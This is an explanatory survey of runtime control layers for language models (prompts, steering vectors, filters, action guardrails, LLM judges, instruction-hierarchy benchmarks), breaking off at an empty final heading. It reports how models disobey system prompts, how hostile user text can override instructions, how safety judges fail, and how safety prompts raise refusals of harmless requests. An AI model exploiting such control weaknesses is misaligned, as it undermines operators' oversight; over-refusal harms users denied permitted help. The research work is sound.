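# Runtime control layers for language models: designs and evidence of effectiveness

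## What is a runtime control layer?

A runtime control layer is a mechanism that changes how a deployed language model behaves without changing its weights, the numbers set during training that determine what text the model produces from a given input. For example, a bank that wants its chatbot to avoid tax advice could train the model further, which would change the weights, or it could add a control layer around or inside the model. That layer could rewrite the instructions as the conversation goes on, filter the answers, check every transaction the model tries to start, or slightly adjust the quantities the model computes while it processes text. The model that a control layer acts on is called the host model.

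A control layer is one part of a larger system, not one of the layers of a neural network, which are the successive stages of its computation. *Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) describes the larger system as a stack of ten levels at which people can exert control, from the voltage of the chips at the bottom to public policy at the top. Training is the fifth level. Runtime control occupies some of the levels above it, where Perrier places output filters, edits to activations, safety classifiers and limits on the tools an agent may use. The levels interact, so badly prepared training data, for instance, can undermine a sophisticated output filter.

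### From text to output

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes how a language model answers a question typed into a chat window, such as "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" Software first joins the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's messages), any earlier conversation and the question, in that order. A tokenizer splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one an index number. Each index number is then converted to an embedding, a list of perhaps 768 or 1,024 numbers. The embeddings pass through the stages of the network, which recompute the list at every position and mix in information from earlier positions. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. The last stage produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Software picks one token, appends it to the text and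 runs the network again, until the model produces a special token that ends the response.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, use a small example to show how a model gets from activations to a token. A customer-support model has just processed the words "refund order please". A real model would have thousands of activations at the last position, but this example has two, *h* = (1.0, 0.5). Each candidate for the next token has a learned vector *w* and a bias *b*, and its score is *z* = *w* · *h* + *b*. The candidate for looking up the order has *w* = (2.0, 1.0) and *b* = 0, so its score is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 + 0 = 2.5.

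| Candidate next token | *w* | *b* | Score *z* | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| look up the order | (2.0, 1.0) | 0.0 | 2.5 | 0.637 |
| escalate the case | (1.0, 0.5) | 0.1 | 1.35 | 0.202 |
| ask for clarification | (0.5, 1.0) | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.142 |
| deny the request | (−1.0, 0.0) | 0.0 | −1.0 | 0.019 |

The softmax function turns scores into probabilities. For each candidate with score *z*, it raises *e* to the power *z*/*T* and divides the result by the sum of these values over all candidates. *T* is the temperature, which is 1 in the table. At 0.5 the top candidate's probability rises to 0.869, and at 2.0 it falls to 0.453.

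Decoding means choosing a token using these probabilities. Always taking the most probable token leads to an order lookup every time, while drawing at random according to the probabilities leads to a denial in about one run in fifty. In a chatbot, this difference might only change the wording. In an agent, which is a model that can call other programs, software parses the finished text into a command and runs it, so a denial means a customer loses a refund.

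### Where a layer can act, and who can use it

A layer can intervene at five places on this path: the instructions, the activations, the choice of token, the finished text and the action. In practice, these differ in the access to the model they require. Makers of open-weight models release the weights for anyone with the hardware to run, while makers of closed models keep the weights and let customers send and receive text.

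Any customer can control a model through its instructions, because this requires access only to text. The software for doing so can be elaborate. *Gubernaut* (2026) surrounds a host model with five modules, one of which rates the emotional intensity of each incoming message. A controller with fixed rules uses the ratings to regulate how the host composes its reply. Customers can also check or change the finished text. A guardrail classifier, a separate model that labels inputs or outputs as allowed or not allowed, can block an answer, and another model can rewrite it. Some providers now sell such checks along with the model. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), customers have been able since June to request moderation scores for both input and output in the same call that generates the answer.

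When the customer's own software executes a model's actions, those actions also reach the customer as text. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) defines a runtime guardrail as a control that intervenes during execution by "allowing, denying, delaying, escalating, or reshaping actions". Such a guardrail suits cases where harm must be prevented and a machine can observe the relevant facts; an audit works better if crucial context emerges only later. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, built a runtime guardrail for a software replica of an electricity transmission grid. In their own tests, its four safety rules held in all 1,416 runs across four language models, and enforcement took 12 to 16 milliseconds. When the provider runs the agent, it can also run the guardrail. Since the end of October,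 OpenAI has offered eligible customers a model that approves or denies an agent's requests to use tools.

The choice of token is harder for a layer to control. In the refund example, a layer that forbids denial sets that candidate's probability to zero and rescales the rest to 0.649, 0.206 and 0.145. Other layers raise or lower the probabilities without setting any to zero, often using a reward model, which is trained to score text by how well it meets a preference. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as modulating the model's output distribution without updating its parameters. To do this, the layer has to read and change the token probabilities, and closed providers have been withdrawing even read access. In January 2026 a developer reported on OpenAI's user forum, in a post headed *GPT-5.1/5.2*, that those two models still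 returned the probabilities, but only with reasoning switched off and not when the output had to follow a fixed format. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, returns no token probabilities and accepts no custom temperature. A customer can still request several complete answers and keep the best one, because this requires only the text.

The customer has no access to the model's activations. A steering vector is a direction in activation space that a control layer adds to the activations to strengthen or weaken a behaviour. In the refund example, adding the vector (−1.2, 1.0) to *h* makes it (−0.2, 1.5). Asking for clarification then has a probability of 0.398 and looking up the order 0.295, so the most probable action has changed without any change to the weights. (Real steering usually acts at a middle stage of the network, and later stages then process the altered numbers, so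 its result is much less predictable than in this example.) Steering requires the ability to run the model and interrupt its computation, so it is available only to the provider or to someone using an open-weight model.

This division also affects who is responsible for controlling the model. The customer of a closed model controls the prompt and any checks they put around the model, but depends on the provider for everything inside it. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can intervene at all five places, but no provider filters or monitors the model for them.

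### The alternatives: prompting and fine-tuning

Strictly read, the definition of a control layer also covers a fixed system prompt, but researchers treat plain prompting as the baseline that a layer has to beat. Language models are heavily trained to follow instructions, so prompting is the obvious way to control them, and it adds little computation. *On representation steering* (Wu, 2025) estimates that a 400-token instruction adds well under 1 per cent to the computation once the whole context runs to a few thousand tokens. This weakens the common argument that a steering vector takes less computation than a prompt.

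A prompt changes the context and therefore the activations, but not the weights. As Jurafsky and Martin point out, whatever the model picked up from the prompt is gone when the conversation ends. The weakness of prompting is that it depends on how the model responds to wording. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) review earlier work and find that results shift with the phrasing of an instruction and the order of the examples in the prompt.

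Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's weights or adds trained weights to it. The simplest form is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect instructions with good responses and train the model to predict each response, token by token, given the instruction. Early models needed this training because they could respond to an instruction with a plausible continuation of the text instead of a helpful answer. In an example reproduced by Jurafsky and Martin, GPT was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and produced only a similar request about the theory of gravity.

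Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes a lot of computing resources and can damage abilities the model already had. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer resources because it freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. For a weight matrix *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the model computes with *W* + *AB* instead, where *A* is 4,096 by 8 and *B* is 8 by 4,096. *W* has about 16.8 million entries, and *A* and *B* together have 65,536, or 0.4 per cent as many. The 8 is the rank, which developers can raise or lower.

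In supervised fine-tuning, a language model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which people or another model preferred. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model on these pairs, then adjust the language model's weights so that its answers score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the pairs directly, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one while keeping the model close to where it started. The preferred answer isn't necessarily good. In one pair that Jurafsky and Martin adapt from a widely used dataset, the question is whether ketchup counts as a smoothie. The preferred answer was the false claim that Americans call all processed food in bottles smoothies, and the rejected answer was just "Yes".

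This kind of training can teach a model a whole system of values. For example, Anthropic trains its Claude models with a document it published in January 2026, titled *Claude's new constitution*.

The line between fine-tuning and control layers is not always clear. Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) learns its intervention by training, as LoRA does, but applies it to the activations and leaves the weights frozen. Ostermann and colleagues count it as steering despite its name. They are right by the definition above, although ReFT lacks the advantage of needing no training.

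### Three things called "control of meaning"

Developers of control layers often promise control over what a model means, and the phrase covers at least three different achievements.

One use of a runtime control layer is to control which concepts an answer expresses. In Wu's example, a model must mention the Golden Gate Bridge in every answer, whatever the question. A developer can request this in a system prompt or push the model towards it with a steering vector. Success is easy to observe by checking whether the answer mentions the bridge.

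Another kind of control is over what a term or command is allowed to mean. Hydari and Iqbal describe a data agent that may query a database for customers whose status is "active" on one run, and for those whose status is "active" or "pending" on another. Both queries mention the right concept, but if the company counts only customers with the status "active" as active, the second query is wrong. A layer that holds this definition could reject the query before it runs. Success here means conforming to a written rule.

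The last kind is control over which values an answer favours. In one of Jurafsky and Martin's preference pairs, a parent wants to go to the cinema and asks the model to chat with their daughter in the meantime, pretending to be them. The preferred answer declines to be dishonest and suggests a babysitter, while the rejected one asks for the daughter's name. The answers differ in how they weigh honesty against convenience, rather than in their topic or in how they interpret an ambiguous word. People can reasonably disagree about that weighting, but not about whether an answer mentions a bridge.

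Evidence that one kind of control works does not show that the others work. For example, a vector may reliably make a model talk about honesty but leave it just as likely to impersonate a parent.

### Why add a layer, and the main doubt

The usual argument for a runtime control layer begins with speed. Retraining takes data, hardware and time, while an operator can switch a layer on, adjust it or remove it at once. Ostermann and colleagues make this case for steering, and add that it can serve "contextual customization". One host model could, at the same time and with the same weights, follow strict rules in a children's tutoring service and looser ones in a law firm that handles violent crime. Fine-tuning would need a separate version of the model, or at least a separate LoRA, for each. Ostermann and colleagues also acknowledge that switching interventions on and off during use makes it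 harder to establish afterwards what caused a given answer and who is accountable for it.

The other attraction of a runtime control layer is that people can inspect it. *Think Before You Act* (2026), which proposes its own layer, contrasts values trained into the weights with rules that software supplies at each call, and calls the rules "explicit, auditable, and modifiable without retraining". This seems right for written rules, since an auditor can read them, though reading them does not establish that the model follows them. The claim is weaker for steering vectors. A direction in activation space may correspond to a concept that people recognise, but Ostermann and colleagues warn that being able to change a behaviour can give a false sense of understanding it.

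The main doubt about all such layers is that they leave the host model's dispositions unchanged. When Mylonas and colleagues removed their gate from the grid system, the same model executed every gated action without approval. This shows that the gate had been preventing unapproved actions and that the model did not hold back on its own. Layers that select among a host's outputs are also limited by the host. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) points out that methods based on sampling depend on the host's ability to generate good candidates. A layer made of instructions can fail even while it is in place because, as Wu notes, a hostile user's text can override or dilute the instructions.

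How much a runtime control layer relies on the host model depends on where the layer acts. A gate in ordinary code can stop a forbidden command whether or not the model cooperates, though it will let through a harmful command that nobody thought to forbid. A layer that works through instructions or activations relies on the model for everything that happens after it intervenes. Training the model does not fully solve this problem either. *Think Before You Act* argues that values in the weights yield only probabilistic compliance, and that RLHF degrades under attack, on unfamiliar inputs and over long sequences of actions. This assessment comes from a paper that proposes a competing approach, but few developers of trained models would claim that their training works every time.

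## How can one tell whether a control layer works?

A sound test of a control layer measures its efficacy (how far it produces the intended behaviour), its side effects (unintended changes), its persistence under new inputs, and the computation and delay it adds. Suppose a developer adds a steering vector and the model starts to mention the Golden Gate Bridge. The vector has an effect, but the developer doesn't yet know whether the answers are still useful, whether the effect persists in other languages, or whether one sentence in the system prompt would have worked as well.

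*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers the first three with SteerScope, a suite of 15 metrics for steering. One measures efficacy, eleven measure side effects, one measures persistence across languages, and two measure how much a method depends on its training data. None measures computation or delay, so an operator has to measure those separately.

Several side-effect metrics are capability benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers. Researchers run them with the layer on and off and compare the results. Another metric counts how often the model refuses harmless requests. It is needed because a layer that made the model refuse everything would get a perfect safety score.

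### Combining three scores into one

The usual score for steering comes from *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). An LLM judge (a language model that scores another model's answers) gives each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for how well it expresses the target concept, how relevant it is to the user's instruction, and how fluent it is. The scores are separate because, when asked for a single rating, the judge usually did not lower it for a missing concept as long as the answer followed the instruction. Fluency needs its own score because a model can produce fragments that relate to both the concept and the instruction but make no sense.

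The overall score for an answer is the harmonic mean of concept *C*, relevance *I* and fluency *F*:

*O* = 3 / (1/*C* + 1/*I* + 1/*F*)

An answer with concept 2, relevance 1 and fluency 2 gets an overall score of 3/(1/2 + 1 + 1/2) = 1.5, slightly below its ordinary average of 1.67. If any of the three scores is 0, the overall score is 0. An ordinary average would give 1.33 to an answer with concept 2, relevance 2 and fluency 0, which is far too high for an unreadable answer.

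Researchers then average *O* over many answers, which hides how consistent the layer is. A mean of 1.0 could come from a layer that is mediocre every time or from one that is perfect half the time and useless otherwise. Scales also differ between benchmarks. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula with scores from 0 to 4, so 1.5 on its benchmark, SteerEval, is a poor result.

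### Why one steering strength can mislead

Wu and colleagues print several answers to a request to explain natural selection, from a model steered towards "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences". At strength 0.2, their own method produces a cheerful comparison with a playground, and the judge finds no trace of the concept. At 1.0 the answer describes a meadow full of sunset-coloured birds and scores 1, 1 and 2, or 1.2 overall. At 1.2 it is about laughter and picnics and never gets to natural selection. (The ratings printed beside this last answer are 0 for concept and 2 for relevance, which is backwards. They match the ratings printed for the weakest setting, so this may be a copying error.)

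A score at one strength therefore depends heavily on how the researchers chose that strength. If they choose it using the same questions they report results on, the score overstates how well the method works. AxBench avoids this by trying 14 strengths on half of the instructions and scoring the best one on the other half. SteerEval uses a separate validation set. SteerScope uses the same prompts to choose the strength and to produce its main English scores, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the results somewhat optimistic.

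Testing a method at a single strength, even a fairly chosen one, gives only one data point. Testing each method across its full range of strengths and plotting side effects against efficacy is more informative. At any given efficacy, the method with the lower curve does less damage. If the curves cross, the better method depends on how much control the operator needs.

Drawing such a curve requires a single number for side effects. SteerScope divides the loss on each of the eleven metrics by the range of that metric's scale, then averages the results. A fall in fluency from 2.0 to 1.8 counts as 0.1, as does a fall in accuracy from 70 to 60 per cent. This average can hide a large loss on one metric. If refusals of harmless requests rose from 5 to 60 per cent and nothing else changed, the average would be only 0.05. To check how much their main comparison depended on equal weights, Yang and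 colleagues drew a million random sets of weights. The comparison held in more than 99 per cent of draws when weights were uniformly random, but in only 89 per cent on the smaller host model when a few metrics carried most of the weight.

### New inputs

SteerScope measures persistence by steering the model with a vector built from English examples and then prompting it in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. For each language, the gain is the steered model's overall score minus the unsteered model's. Retention is the average gain in the four new languages divided by the gain in English, so a retention of 1 means the average gain matches the gain in English.

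The combined score matters because a method can look completely successful on the concept score alone while relevance and fluency suffer. DiffMean, a simple method, steers with the difference between average activations on texts with and without the concept. On the smaller host it raised the concept score by 0.31 both in English and in the other languages, but its retention was only 0.46 because the losses in relevance and fluency more than doubled in the other languages. Both SteerScope and AxBench cut answers off at 128 tokens, so their results provide little evidence about how a layer behaves over a long answer.

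### Filters and rare events

A filter needs different measures, because most of what it reads is harmless. Suppose that 1 exchange in 10,000 is harmful, and that a guardrail classifier detects 95 per cent of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. In a million exchanges, the counts are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
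| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 flagged exchanges, or 0.94 per cent, are harmful. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless exchanges, 99 per cent of the same filter's flags would be correct. For half of its flags to be correct in the million exchanges, its false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500. Whether a false positive rate of 1 per cent is tolerable depends on what a flag triggers. A second, more careful check adds little work, but an outright refusal would block 105 harmless exchanges for every harmful one.

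Some filters use a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a property from the model's activations. Training finds a direction *w* such that the product *h* · *w* is high for activations *h* from texts with the property and low for the rest. A common measure of a probe is the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one; guessing gives 0.5. Probes averaged 0.94 on AxBench, but a classifier that only counted words reached 0.91, so vocabulary alone was enough for most of that score. This measure also ignores how rare the property is, so Wu and colleagues repeated the test with only about 1 per cent positives.

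Researchers sometimes use probes to check whether a layer has worked, but a probe can show only that information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it. When Wu and colleagues steered with the probes' directions, the average overall score was just 0.10 out of 2.

### How far to trust an LLM judge

SteerScope scores 5,000 answers for each method at each strength, which is too many for people to read, so a judge scores them instead. To validate the judge, Yang and colleagues rely on a check from AxBench, in which five people each scored 30 steered answers. The judge's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.58, and the human ratings correlated with each other at 0.57. The judge was therefore about as good as another person, but the people disagreed a lot. Averaging over thousands of answers reduces the effect of random disagreement but doesn't remove a consistent bias.

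Other checks on steered text suggest that agreement with human annotators depends on what the judge assesses. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), the judge only had to decide whether a concept was present, and it matched one human annotator on 94 per cent of labels. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) used three annotators and 200 outputs to check judgements of whether steering had brought out a particular style of reasoning. Agreement ranged from 75 per cent for planning to 85 per cent for checking an answer from several perspectives. Both checks were small, and the researchers had chosen the judges themselves.

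Percentages like these can flatter a judge. If a judge and a person each call 90 per cent of answers harmless, they will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. If the two agree on 91 per cent of answers and would agree on 82 per cent by chance, κ is (0.91 − 0.82)/0.18 = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

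*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges over about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, a set of paired answers with human preferences, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. Ties may explain part of this gap, since the raw figure excludes them. GPT-4o-mini, the judge in both AxBench and SteerScope, ranked nineteenth, with a kappa of 0.40. On JudgeBench, where the correct verdict is a matter of fact, its kappa was 0.33, compared with 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. Choosing between two answers is a different task from rating how clearly a text expresses a concept, and the judges' ranks changed a lot from one benchmark to the next. These results are a good reason to rerun the steering benchmarks with a stronger judge, though they don't refute those benchmarks.

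Repeating a judgment is not enough to expose bias. Two of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested gave highly consistent verdicts on repeated runs, yet strongly favoured answers in one of the two positions. Answer order can't affect AxBench or SteerScope, which rate one answer at a time, but format and length might. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and the other with headings and lists. Four judges chose the formatted version in 73 to 97 per cent of a sample of pairs, while two people chose it 57 per cent of the time on average. A layer that pushed its host towards bullet points might therefore look better than it is.

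The evidence on whether answer length affects judges' verdicts is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict, but Soumik found that three judges clearly preferred longer answers and another slightly preferred shorter ones. Soumik's test seems more informative because he padded answers that were otherwise equally good.

Judges may also favour text from their own model family. *MetaSteer* (2026) warns that in steering research a single model often both generates and evaluates outputs. In AxBench, for example, GPT-4o-mini wrote the training examples and graded the results. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that a model may prefer its own text simply because that text is better, so it's hard to say how much this matters. The easy remedy is to use different families for the two jobs. SteerScope takes its training examples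 from DeepSeek-V3.2. *Genesis Steering* (2026) uses a judge from a different family than the models it steers, and compares the judge's refusal labels with those of a separate classifier and a simple text-pattern search, finding agreement (kappa) between 0.68 and 0.76.

The most worrying results concern safety judgments. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared several specialised judges with human labels on answers to adversarial prompts and found that the judges performed close to chance. The judges were older models, and people had labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged, so the sample contained unusually many hard cases. But developers had also validated the judges on ordinary text, and attacks produce strange text. Strong steering does too, so this explanation still applies to control layers. The paper also found cases where the judges agreed almost unanimously and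 were wrong, so adding more judges is not a reliable fix.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, a recent general-purpose model, did much better in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026). It judged 185 responses that a person had also labelled without seeing its verdicts. Kappa was 0.86 for harmful compliance and 0.91 for refusal, both fairly concrete questions. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found judges better at spotting explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and less reliable on subjective criteria. This makes it harder to test control over values, where the criteria are often subjective.

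Researchers can correct for a judge's errors if they measure them. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's true and false positive rates into the estimate. In the simplest version of this correction, if a judge catches 90 per cent of harmful answers, wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless ones, and flags 20 per cent of all answers, the estimated share of harmful answers is (0.20 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 12.5 per cent. The correction fails if steering changes the error rates, so the human-labelled sample used to measure them has to include steered answers. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on getting content cited by AI search tools, also suggests hiding from the judge which condition produced each answer and keeping at least one measure that needs no judge.

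### Which baselines a test needs

Running the host model without a control layer gives a baseline for measuring the layer's effect. On SteerEval, one unsteered host scored 1.61 out of 4 overall when the target was a broadly described sentiment. A simple steering method raised the score to 2.01, a gain of 0.40.

Comparing a control layer with a carefully written prompt shows whether the layer does more than the operator could achieve by asking the model. SteerScope includes both a fixed sentence telling the model to use the concept and a prompt that another model wrote for each concept. On the smaller host in English, the fixed sentence raised the concept score by 0.77 and lowered relevance by 0.30, while the tailored prompt raised the concept score by 0.96 and lowered relevance by only 0.11. Comparing a new layer with the fixed sentence alone will therefore make the layer look better than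 it should.

Comparing the control layer with a model fine-tuned on the same examples, for instance with LoRA, shows whether ordinary training would have used the data just as well. If so, the layer needs some other advantage to justify it, such as the ability to switch it off.

The last baseline is a random intervention. SteerScope builds one by shuffling the labels on the training examples before computing a DiffMean vector, so that the vector no longer corresponds to the concept. If the random vector reduces harmful answers as much as the intended one, the layer probably works by disrupting the model in general. A filter could likewise be compared with one that blocks the same share of messages at random, and a controller that responds to users' emotions could be compared with one that receives ratings from the wrong conversations.

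Baselines also need proper tuning. Sparse autoencoders scored poorly on AxBench. These networks break activations down into many features, each of which ideally matches a concept. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose and labelled the features with their own supervised procedure and came close to the benchmark's LoRA result. The original scores therefore reflected how the features were chosen and labelled, as well as the method itself.

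### Who ran the test

The weakest evidence that a control layer works is a developer's own test, such as the trial of the safety gate for the electricity grid described above. Such a test can show that the layer works under some conditions, but the developer chooses the tasks, the baselines and how much to tune each one. An independent evaluation is run by people who did not design any of the methods compared.

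A benchmark that includes its creators' own method is stronger evidence, because it tests rival methods on the same tasks and others can rerun it. AxBench, for example, includes its creators' method ReFT-r1, which beat every other steering method but lost to prompting. The loss is more convincing than the win because the creators had no obvious reason to want it.

The strongest evidence comes from tests by outsiders. SteerScope and SteerEval seem to be such tests, as neither team appears to have entered a method of its own. But outsiders can still set a method up badly. SteerScope applies all single-layer methods at layer 20, which the developers of three of them use. This choice probably puts DiffMean at a disadvantage, since on AxBench it scored 0.30 at layer 10 of the smaller host and only 0.18 at layer 20.

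Separate teams can also use the same evaluation method. SteerScope adopted AxBench's three-part scoring and its judge, GPT-4o-mini, so any bias in that model's ratings could affect both sets of results. SteerEval uses a different OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini.

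## Can instructions and separate value modules govern a model from outside?

The simplest way to govern a model from outside is a system prompt that states principles, for example that the assistant must be honest, discuss only banking and give no tax advice. Nothing forces the model to comply. Some developers train their models to follow an "instruction hierarchy", which ranks the system prompt above the user's messages, and those above text that tools return. When a user asks for something the system prompt forbids, the prompt governs the model only to the extent that the model follows this hierarchy.

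### Do models obey the system prompt?

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 499 conflicts between a system prompt and a single user message. In some tests the user asks directly for what the system prompt forbids, while in others the conflict is indirect, as when the system prompt forbids the word "example" and the user asks for "a couple of examples". On average, the models followed the system prompt in 84.6 per cent of conflicts, compared with 96.6 per cent of cases where the user's request was compatible with it. In the conflicts, GPT-5.4 followed the system prompt 98.3 per cent of the time and Qwen 3 235B 60.4 per cent.

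How often models complied depended heavily on the type of rule. They kept to limits on topic and opinion 93.8 per cent of the time and to a ban on one particular tool 89.5 per cent of the time, but they kept to a ban on all tools only 53.2 per cent of the time.

The wording of a rule also affects how often models follow it. In 99 scenarios where the user directly asked for a violation, models kept a plain rule 78.3 per cent of the time. Adding clauses such as an instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule raised this to 93.2 per cent. The score fell to 85.0 per cent when the prompt also dictated the exact refusal, but models then had to produce that refusal as well as keep the rule, so the fall doesn't show that they broke the rule more often.

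Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, got much worse results from 14 open-weight models. They wrote 1,080 scenarios, each with instructions that no single reply can satisfy. For instance, the operator asks for field names in one style of capitals, the user asks for another, and code checks which style the reply used. Every Qwen model followed an operator's rule at the start of the system message in fewer than half of its conflicts with later instructions. Qwen3-14B followed it in only 6 per cent when answering without reasoning first. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which were trained to follow the hierarchy, followed the operator's rule in most conflicts.

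Laddha and colleagues also moved the operator's rule from the system message to an ordinary user message, where a label named the operator as its source. On tasks that involved calling tools or writing files, every model, including gpt-oss, followed the rule more often when it was in the user message, by 6 to 49 percentage points. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found something similar in three of eight models, which followed the system prompt less often than a test with both instructions in the user's message would predict. In Laddha and colleagues' two-way conflicts, at most 2.9 per cent of replies flagged the conflict or hedged, according to a keyword count.

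Two differences between the tests may explain why these results seem to conflict with the average of 84.6 per cent. McCauley and colleagues included many closed models, which averaged 88.7 per cent, against 78.6 for open-weight ones. Their system prompts also set boundaries that the user then tries to cross. In the other test, the operator and user each state a preference about the same detail, and a model could reasonably treat the operator's preference as a default that the user may change. An operator who means a rule to be binding should probably say so in the rule.

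Older benchmarks, including IHEval (2025), also found that models often break the instruction hierarchy, according to Laddha and colleagues. Larger models do not always comply more. *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (2026) tested models that process images as well as text, and found that when instructions conflicted, compliance in one Qwen family fell from 19.1 per cent in the smallest model to 8.4 per cent in the largest. In the same benchmark, imposing a system message cut Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on the underlying tasks from 83.1 to 52.4 per cent, even without a conflict.

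### What a safety prompt changes

A safety prompt can make a model refuse more harmful requests in two ways. The model may get better at recognising them, or it may refuse more of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separate the two with signal detection theory. Let *H* be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and *FA* the share of safe requests that it refuses. Then:

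*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*FA*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*FA*)]

Here *z*(*x*) is the value below which a share *x* of a standard normal distribution falls, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. A higher *d*′ means the model separates safe from unsafe requests better. A lower *c* means it refuses more readily.

Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models eight kinds of system prompt. The average *c* was 0.302 under prompts that put refusal first and 0.553 under prompts that put direct answers first, and it moved in the same direction for all 13 models. The models' ability to separate requests, *d*′, changed much less. It was 2.46 under the direct-answer prompts and 2.25 under prompts that told the model to rely on evidence, and most other differences were not significant.

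For example, if a model's *d*′ stays at 2.3, moving *c* from 0.553 to 0.302 raises its refusals of unsafe requests from 72 to 80 per cent and its refusals of safe requests from 4.4 to 7.3 per cent. More explicit prompts also increased refusals without reliably improving discrimination between the two.

The result is less certain for the three frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, than for the ten open-weight models, because the frontier models answered only 28 to 30 requests each. The main judge was also a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. But if the finding holds, writing better principles into a prompt will mostly change how cautious a model is. To get the model to recognise more cases correctly, an operator would have to choose a better model or add something beyond the prompt.

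### A controller that chooses the instructions

One response is to move some of the judgement from the host to a separate component. *Gubernaut* does this for emotional tone and is meant to stop an assistant from becoming heated or defensive when a user attacks it.

At each turn a small model, the appraiser, reads the incoming message and produces two numbers: intensity *I*, from 0 to 1, and valence *v*, from −1 (hostile) to +1 (friendly). Ordinary code then computes the provocation:

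*P* = *I* × max(0, −*v*)

A friendly message has a positive *v*, so its provocation is 0 however intense it is. The controller keeps a running level of arousal and updates it with a gain *g* and a constant decay *d*, keeping the result within fixed limits:

arousal ← clip(arousal + *g* × *P* − *d*)

Arousal selects one of a few fixed instructions for the host, each with a temperature limit. The default instruction is to attend calmly to the evidence. When arousal is above a threshold, the host receives an inhibiting instruction to answer the evidence and not mirror hostility, and the temperature limit drops. For a few turns after that, if the current message is not hostile, the host receives a recovery instruction stating that the tension is over. A single very intense hostile message triggers inhibition at once, and a separate measure of repetition triggers an instruction to try a new angle.

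*Gubernaut* doesn't disclose its constants, so this run uses invented constants and ratings. The gain is 0.5, the decay is 0.1, and the inhibition threshold is 0.4. Recovery lasts two turns, and the immediate trigger requires an intensity of 0.9.

| Turn | Message | *I* | *v* | *P* | Arousal | Instruction | Temperature limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Excited, friendly request | 0.8 | +0.6 | 0 | 0 | default | 0.7 |
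| 2 | Mild insult | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.30 | 0.05 | default | 0.7 |
| 3 | Harsh insult | 0.8 | −0.75 | 0.60 | 0.25 | default | 0.7 |
| 4 | Harsh insult | 0.8 | −0.75 | 0.60 | 0.45 | inhibit | 0.3 |
| 5 | Heartfelt apology | 0.7 | +0.4 | 0 | 0.35 | recovery | 0.7 |
| 6 | Cooperative question | 0.3 | +0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | recovery | 0.7 |
| 7 | Cooperative question | 0.2 | +0.3 | 0 | 0.15 | default | 0.7 |

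Turns 3 and 4 have identical ratings but lead to different instructions because arousal has built up in between. The formula includes valence because the first version of the controller used intensity alone, so it counted a sincere apology, which is often intense, as more pressure. Under that version, the apology in turn 5 would have added 0.25 to arousal. Valence measures tone, not intent, so an attack in a warm tone can still pass as friendly.

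The controller reads only numbers, so a user cannot give it a written command. This protection is limited because the appraiser and the host both read the user's text, and the host has to obey the instruction that the controller selects. *Gubernaut* is in effect a system prompt that changes from turn to turn, so everything above about obedience to system prompts applies to it.

### What the *Gubernaut* test leaves unknown

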